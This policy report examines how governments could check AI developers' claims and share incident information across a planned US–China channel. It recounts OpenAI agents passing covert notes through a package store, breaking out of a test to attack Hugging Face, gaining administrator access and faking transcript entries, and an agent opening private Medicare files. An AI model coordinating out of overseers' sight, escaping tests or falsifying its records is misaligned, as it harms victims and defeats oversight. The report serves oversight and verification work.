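The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of a UK government department. Its funding pays for expertise, but no statute lets it demand a model from a company. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China while in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament gave AISI the power to punish developers, companies that now volunteer early versions of their models might become much more careful about what they send.

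The AI Office has had the right to demand access to models since August 2026. But its staff also write guidance, promote European AI and supervise other parts of the AI Act, so only some of them could test a model. The Office will probably need outside experts for its first full evaluation.

### Testing what a model can do

Testers can check a claim about a model's abilities by running the model. AISI builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and has models attack them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders, so the result did not show that Mythos could take over a well-guarded company. Still, a government could safely tell another state that the model can complete such an attack under these conditions.

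A reassuring result takes many more attempts. Suppose a model fails all ten times. A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time would still fail ten times in a row in about one series out of twenty:

0.74¹⁰ = 0.05

To be equally sure that the success rate is below 1 percent, testers would need about 300 failed attempts in a row. Long attacks use a lot of computing power, so this would take up a good part of a small institute's budget, and the result would apply only to the prompts and tools the testers had tried. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

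An institute can test a model without the developer's help if anyone can download its weights. The AI Security Institute tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyber tasks and found that they performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In September 2025 CAISI evaluated three DeepSeek models and found that agents running on the most secure of them were about 12 times as likely as agents running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked with.

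The Chinese government can run tests like these on open American models. But the most capable American models are closed, so it has to rely on someone else's tests of those.

Institutes can also test together. In November 2024 the American and British institutes and Singapore's testers ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. Two governments might get different scores from one model even if neither cheated, so they would have to agree beforehand on the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. China did not belong to the network of institutes that organised the exercise.

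When governments test a closed model, the company chooses which version to send, so testers can't be sure it is the one the public uses. Huawei's examiners in Britain had the same difficulty. A hash of the weights would confirm that the two versions match only if someone independent recomputed it on the servers that run the public product.

### Safeguards and the people behind them

Government institutes can check a company's safeguards by trying to defeat them. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

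AISI's testers needed things only OpenAI could give them, including versions of the system with some protections switched off. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to fix the flaws CAISI found, but the public has no evidence for this beyond the company's statement.

Software filters are only part of a company's safeguards. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI says that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network on 27 June 2026. Staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test that were passing notes to one another through Artifactory, a service that stores software packages for them to install. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Eleven days later, agents in the same kind of test began the breakout that led to the Hugging Face attack.

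An institute that tested the finished model before release could not have found this weakness, because it lay in how people responded to an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about the whole incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders also need to know whether a company's monitors cover every use of its models and what happens when a monitor raises a concern.

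### Repeating part of a training run

Claims about training are hard to check from outside, because the finished model does not show how many chips the developer used or for how long. No institute could simply repeat the training. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, which can in theory do about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second between them. For a model at the American reporting threshold:

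10²⁶ ÷ (5.4 × 10¹⁸) = 18.5 million seconds, or about 214 days

In 2023 researchers at the University of Toronto and Harvard proposed checking samples of the training run instead. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals during training. An inspector later picks a few intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy using the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. The developer could also file a hash of each copy on the day it is saved, as it might for an incident log.

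Suppose a run lasts 90 days and the developer saves a copy every hour, which makes 2,160 intervals. Repeating 20 of them takes less than 1 percent of the original computing, or about two days on Isambard-AI. If the developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals, the inspector would very probably catch at least one:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent

If the developer had falsified only 1 percent, the chance would fall to 18 percent, so the inspector would have to repeat far more of the run.

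This check has serious drawbacks. The inspector needs the data and the code, which are among the company's most valuable secrets, so the work would probably have to take place on the company's premises. Large training runs never repeat exactly, because tiny rounding differences build up across thousands of chips, so the two sides would have to agree on how close a match must be. The researchers tried their method on small language models, not frontier ones. The method also cannot reveal a run that the company never declared.

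Some tools for finding undeclared computing already exist. Satellites can spot large data centres, and electricity bills give a rough idea of how much computing they do. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software that lets customers show roughly where their chips are, partly from how long the chips take to respond to a distant server. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away.

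Governments do not yet have a trustworthy way to tell what AI chips are being used for. Proposals include devices that monitor the traffic between chips to distinguish training from serving customers, and chips that keep a tamper-proof record of their own work. Baker and colleagues note that much of this technology does not exist yet. Even if it did, rival governments would have to check that the devices contained no back doors, and most chips in use would be older ones without the new features. Solving these problems will take years, so a government that wants to confirm a company's computing figures today has to look at its purchase records and power use and talk to its staff.

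### What happened at Hugging Face

During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI could not have given another government an accurate account, because it didn't know the attack was happening. Its AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on the 16th. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own network on the 19th, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced it on the 21st. If a foreign government had asked on 15 July whether American AI agents were responsible for the attack, OpenAI could honestly have said it knew of nothing, and an official in Washington would have passed that on.

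OpenAI later published a detailed report, which said that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The trouble began in May, when an agent in a training run left a note asking whether another agent could upload a file it needed. OpenAI conceded that it could have responded sooner to some early signals. Companies seldom admit such things without reason, so the admission makes the report more credible, but OpenAI still decided what to include.

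OpenAI also brought in outsiders. It named CrowdStrike, a security company, as an adviser checking its understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, examined the agents' behaviour. Three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits, and described the terms they worked under in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

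METR had just set out what such an investigation should be able to do, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its access at OpenAI fell short of that list:

| What METR wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on their main message board |
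| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, because how the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

The researchers found a way to test whether the evidence was complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that its own searches had picked out. On the last visit it supplied a much larger set, covering the agents that had used the main message board. The researchers took 100 random messages from the board and searched the larger set for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Government inspectors could use the same method if they could get both the messages and the transcripts.

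Both records came from OpenAI, however, and agents may have altered one of them before OpenAI copied it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the machines that held it by 19 July. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board but could not rule it out. It also found that agents had faked entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the fakes it found were small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect.

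Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading, even though it was one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Over six days, the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. At that rate, computing alone would use up CAISI's whole annual budget in five to seven and a half months.

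The investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it left out the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought this later episode was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing it, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators also had no mandate to look for similar incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has since alleged that the breach was one of 80 that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. The August findings cannot confirm or refute that allegation.

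OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, except where the report noted otherwise. It also admitted a conflict of interest, because it depends on good relations with the companies and was aware while drafting the report that its treatment of OpenAI could discourage other developers from inviting investigators. It stood by its findings. An inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about losing future invitations.

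Records from Hugging Face, the victim, provided a check that OpenAI did not control. Hugging Face reported that it had cut the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts METR read were consistent with this. In the imagined case of the Chinese port, Beijing could compare the port's own logs with the times and addresses in the American company's account. It could do this without seeing the model, and a match would give it a reason to believe the rest of the account.

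### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Several developers had already shared their most capable internal models with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with information on how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

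Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. Anthropic said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as computing and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish their evidence and conclusions instead. This arrangement is useful to other states, which can read the conclusions without any government having to send the company's data abroad.

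The choice of Accenture weakened the case that the evaluation is independent. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic's own criteria require that evaluators not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it would still risk losing business by writing a damning report.

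In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would be a problem because evaluators learn much of what they need from staff.

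On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the non-profit has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

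The terms protect the evaluators better than the summer's terms did. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

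Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because each evaluator sees only what its assignment requires. That is a fair reading of the terms. METR may set its own priorities only within one training run, whereas an employee who found something odd in another team's records could follow it up. The pilots also last weeks or months, and OpenAI is not obliged to renew them.

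Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. This may be the most useful idea for governments, because an official could repeat such a claim to another state word for word, along with what Apollo found and what it could not examine.

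## The United States–China channel for AI incidents

Since September 2026, American officials have had the promise of a line to Beijing that they could use to pass on a developer's account of an incident once they have checked it. Each government mentioned the line in one sentence when it announced the results of the Washington summit.

### What the two governments agreed

The White House published its text on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both.

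| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two sides agreed on "the establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

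The White House said the presidents also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". This difference matters little because both governments mean the same technology, but a similar difference over the word "incident" would matter a great deal.

Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange because their officials had already talked. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported during the summit that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. It was the first only of Trump's second term, since American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024. No second round followed that meeting before President Biden left office.

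The presidents separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments might therefore communicate about an accident with a military AI system through either the AI channel or the military one.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel on 10 November, in a speech in New York. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to "serious" incidents, a word that neither September text contains. According to EconoTimes'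 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about incidents involving its own models.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle "to explore" a notification mechanism, which is weaker than September's agreement to establish one. The mechanism's scope and operation were still unclear.

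The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese readout mentioned human control but no limits on military systems. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower pledge that people, not AI, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

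It is unclear whether officials held a separate dialogue session in November or whether the presidents' hour together counted as one. On 3 December, members of the administration's Super Intelligence Force met the companies that signed the White House Accord and set dates for auditors, board committees and internal controls. None of the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) requires the companies to report incidents. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

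### What counts, and who answers

Stephen Wu, who founded an investment fund, asked whether "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, according to The Straits Times. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI, VOA reported. The two kinds need different messages. After an accident, the developer's government can explain what happened and confirm that the company has stopped the AI agent. After an attack by a criminal, the government can help find the person behind the account. If the government ordered the attack, it is unlikely to admit it through the channel.

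The threshold for using the channel is equally unsettled. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, and Kyle Chan of Brookings gave VOA different triggers, and whether most of the 2026 cases would qualify depends on which one is used. The table treats each target as if it had been in China.

| Event | Triolo's trigger: unauthorised access by an agent | Chan's trigger: serious physical or economic harm |
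|---|---|---|
| An agent opens non-public files in a health data portal | Yes | Probably not |
| Hundreds of agents break into a platform for sharing models | Yes | Arguable |
| An agent files 20 incomplete applications on a public website | Arguable | No |
| An agent shuts down a port | Yes | Yes |
| A person steals a model's weights | No | Not until someone uses them |

Triolo's trigger is better for reassurance, because the victim sees an intrusion long before anyone can measure the harm. But it would produce more notices, and a government that receives one every week may stop reading them carefully. The two sides could reduce this problem by sending minor cases in a monthly list and keeping the urgent line for agents that nobody has stopped yet.

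Bessent's phrase about each side's own models is also hard to apply when a model's weights are public. Suppose a criminal in a third country downloads a Chinese model, runs it on rented computers in Brazil and breaks into an American hospital. The developer has no logs of the attack and may never hear of it. Lee and Hedlin note that developers see much less of how people use their systems once the weights are public. Washington will probably raise such a case soon, since Bessent already accuses people of using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. A notice from the developer's government would be no use in such a case, so the governments would need a duty to help with the investigation instead.

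The two governments have also not named the people who will answer. Triolo expects the job to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes or new regulators. The US State Department already runs the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, whose link to Moscow has been available for cyber incidents since 2013. The Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the election. But the centre's duty officers are not AI engineers. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has engineers, but too few to staff a line day and night.

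An alert also needs a reply, and according to EconoTimes, nothing public describes what happens after one side sends one. In February 2023, after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful in periods of tension. Technical staff may be more willing to answer than ministers, because any call between ministers is a political signal, but the governments would have to agree in advance that answering is not a concession.

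### How Australia learned of a breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government directly on 10 September, ten to fifteen weeks after the breach and at least ten days after the company found out.

It is not clear whether the US government knew of the breach before the Australian government did. Neither federal law nor California's reporting law appears to have required OpenAI to report it. If Australia had asked the US government in July about an intrusion from American addresses, an official could have called OpenAI and been told, honestly, that it knew of nothing. From August on, the official could have given Australia a useful answer only if OpenAI had chosen to share what it had found.

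Without OpenAI's help, Washington could have told Australia only that the agent did not belong to an American intelligence agency. Australia hardly needed that assurance. The two countries are allies and share intelligence, so few people in Canberra would have taken the breach for an American operation.

If the health portal had been Chinese and the dates the same, that question would have come first. Chinese investigators might have found American addresses in their logs in July and had only their own interpretation of them for weeks. OpenAI largely keeps its services out of mainland China, so it has no regulator there that it would routinely call. Its lawyers would also have wanted to know whether giving a Chinese ministry a technical explanation might break American export rules. The company would probably have gone to Washington first, and an official there would have had to decide what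 to tell Beijing with no procedure to follow.

A working channel would not have helped in June or July, because the delay was in OpenAI's own monitoring. It could have shortened only the weeks between the company's discovery and its call to Canberra. OpenAI's direct notice also had an advantage over an official one, because a company may disclose its own secrets without anyone having to consult the Trade Secrets Act. The Australians got the account from the people who held the logs, though no government had checked it.

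### From an American developer to Beijing

If an American AI agent got into a Chinese port's computers in December 2026, the news would have to go through six steps to reach Beijing by the channel, and stay accurate at each one.

| Step | What obliges anyone to take it | Whose goodwill it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer notices | The Accord's promise of monitoring, for the companies that signed | The developer's |
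| 2. The developer tells a federal office | No specific federal duty; the Super Intelligence Force is still designing a process | The developer's |
| 3. Officials check the account against logs and the model | Voluntary testing agreements, or a subpoena if prosecutors suspect a crime | Usually the developer's |
| 4. Officials clear a message for sending | Ordinary government procedure, with the Trade Secrets Act as a limit | The developer's, if the message contains secrets |
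| 5. The United States tells China | The political promise of September | The US government's |
| 6. Someone corrects the message when more facts emerge | Nothing specific | Both |

At the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to announce by the end of the month a process for controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as CNA quoted the White House. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The controls would strengthen the first step but leave the other five unchanged.

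A chain of voluntary steps is weaker than any one of them. Suppose each step works nine times in ten, and a failure at one does not affect the others:

0.9⁶ = 0.53

Beijing would then receive a timely and accurate message about roughly half of the incidents that warrant one. The nine-in-ten rate is hypothetical, and it is optimistic for the first step after the events of 2026.

The fourth step is much easier if the message is short. An official could write: "At 14:10 today an agent that a private American company was testing entered these two addresses without permission. The company stopped it at 16:45. It was not a US government operation. We will write again within 24 hours." None of this reveals a trade secret. But the official would rely entirely on the company for the facts in the first two sentences, and could write the third only if the armed forces and intelligence agencies answered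 the official's questions. They usually refuse to confirm or deny such things, so the sentence that Beijing most wants to read may be the hardest to clear.

### From a Chinese developer to Washington

Chinese developers have to give their government much more information than American ones do. Since March 2022, a company whose recommendation algorithms can shape public opinion has had to register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The filing covers the type of algorithm and the company's own assessment of its risks. CAC publishes a short description of each algorithm, which foreigners can read.

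China's rules on generative AI followed in August 2023. A public chatbot needs a security assessment and a filing before launch, and 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024. Article 19 also lets regulators require a company to explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how its algorithms work. No American federal regulator has a comparable general power over chatbots.

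The assessment mostly examines what a chatbot writes. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, from subversion to breaches of commercial secrecy. Testers sample 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. This can detect a model that insults the Communist Party, but it was not designed to measure whether an agent will break out of a test environment. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, much as the EU's AI Act excludes testing before release.

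Lee and Hedlin describe newer CAC requirements that are more relevant to the incidents of 2026, including controls on a system's behaviour, traceable models, security tests and protection against loss of control. They also report that officials from CAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, have visited laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. American developers have had similar dealings with the White House.

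On paper, China requires very fast incident reporting. Under CAC rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators must report cybersecurity incidents above a set severity, such as a leak of personal data on more than a million people. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the agency that oversees their sector. If the incident is serious enough, that agency has another half hour to tell CAC and the Ministry of Public Security. Other operators have four hours to tell their provincial cyberspace office.

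If an American agent shut down a Chinese port, Beijing could therefore know within 90 minutes of the port discovering the incident, and its official could call Washington before the American developer had noticed anything. The rules would be much less useful if a Chinese agent broke into an American hospital, because they apply to whoever runs the damaged network, and that network would be in the United States. The 2023 rules do require AI companies to report users who break the law with their services, but an agent that escapes from the company's own test has no such user. Chinese officials could still order the company to explain once they had identified it.

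Several Chinese agencies might each have part of the answer to an American question about an AI incident. Lee and Hedlin list CAC, the industry ministry, the planning commission and the science ministry among the agencies that share supervision of AI. The police receive incident reports, the industry ministry receives reports of software flaws, and the foreign ministry speaks to Washington. Lee and Hedlin judge that China has no equivalent of CAISI. Several Chinese research institutes formed an association in 2025 to represent the country in meetings with foreign safety institutes, but it has no power over companies.

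Secrecy laws then narrow what can leave the country. Anyone who wants to give state secrets to foreigners needs approval from a central ministry or a provincial authority, and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. In 2024 China extended protection to "work secrets", which are not state secrets but whose release could do harm. A company that exports important data needs a CAC security assessment, and the standard time limits add up to more than eleven weeks:

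5 + 7 + 45 = 57 working days

These laws do little to stop an official notice, because the government can approve its own message in an afternoon. They mainly affect the developer's staff. An engineer who answered an American investigator's follow-up question directly could be charged with leaking secrets or, under the counter-espionage law as revised in 2023, with spying. Companies can also face penalties when foreigners hear first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, software used by companies worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

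### Why power over companies does not settle the matter

The Chinese government can probably get an answer out of a developer faster than the US government can, and it can order the developer to switch an agent off. A Chinese declaration could therefore be better informed than an American one. But US officials would still have to decide whether the declaration was true, and the Chinese government's power over the company doesn't help them do that.

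Suppose American investigators think it equally likely that an intrusion by a Chinese agent was an accident or an attack. If Beijing would call it an accident in either case, hearing the word "accident" tells them nothing and the odds stay even. Now suppose Beijing sends the developer's logs and they match the victim's own records. Say that matching logs would turn up nine times in ten after an accident but only one time in ten after an attack, because somebody would have had to forge them well. The chance that it was an attack falls from 50 percent to 10:

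(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10

The same reasoning applies to an American statement to China. A statement is persuasive when it comes with evidence that would have been hard to produce if the statement were false, and a government that controls the company, the courts and the press can produce most kinds of evidence. When OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack, the victim, outside researchers and California's attorney general could all have publicly contradicted its account. Fewer people inside China could safely contradict a Chinese developer's account.

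Control also makes it harder to believe a company that says it was not acting for the state. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work and to keep what they know of it secret, so an American official will know that the law could have required a Chinese company to say this. Chinese officials have a similar suspicion of American developers because of their work for the Pentagon. But an American company can fight its government openly in court, as Anthropic did.

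Heavy pressure from above can make a government less informed. In April 2003, during the SARS epidemic, the Chinese authorities were reporting 37 cases in Beijing. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that the real number was much higher, partly because military hospitals were not passing their figures to the city. On 20 April the government raised the count to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the mayor. China had the legal power to make those hospitals report, but the system failed because institutions answered to different superiors and feared the consequences of bad news. The institutions involved in supervising AI in China also answer to different superiors today, and they may well have the same fear.

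Under rules that World Health Organization members revised in 2005, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing a serious outbreak. The WHO may also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them. A similar clause in the US–China channel would let either side present a victim's logs or a researcher's findings to the other and expect an answer within a fixed time. This would make concealment riskier without requiring either government to open its companies to inspectors.

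### What has to come first

Triolo argues that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and only then could they agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Lee and Hedlin want the United States to make testing of frontier models compulsory, either by making the White House's current framework binding or by passing a law such as the FRONTIER Act. They also want an industry body or government agency to choose and pay the auditors. In China, they want CAC to set the safety and reporting rules, technical bodies to develop the tests, and companies, evaluators and agencies to have enough computing power to run them.

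A possible template comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. It rates models green if they are safe to publish in full, yellow if they need a staged release or restricted access, and red if they must be reviewed before release. If both countries used such a scale, either government could give the other useful information by saying that an incident involved a yellow model, without sharing any test results. However, the two governments would first have to agree on how to sort the models, and developers have a commercial reason to prefer a green rating.

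Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be near the most the US–China relationship can accommodate, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, and thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve these talks. If Chan is right, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones could lead Trump, the channel's main American supporter, to withdraw his support when both sides most needed the channel.

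Triolo is right that laws should come before notices, since a government cannot reliably pass on information that its companies are not required to report. But the two governments could open a line for questions without new laws. Beijing could ask whether an agent is American, and Washington could answer that it has asked the company, that the company has stopped the agent, or that the company refuses to say. Even news of a refusal would be useful to Beijing, and it would give Congress a concrete reason to pass the law that Triolo wants. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the presidents' agreements will succeed only if officials can turn them into working arrangements. Naming the two offices and testing the line with an invented incident would be easy first steps in Miami.
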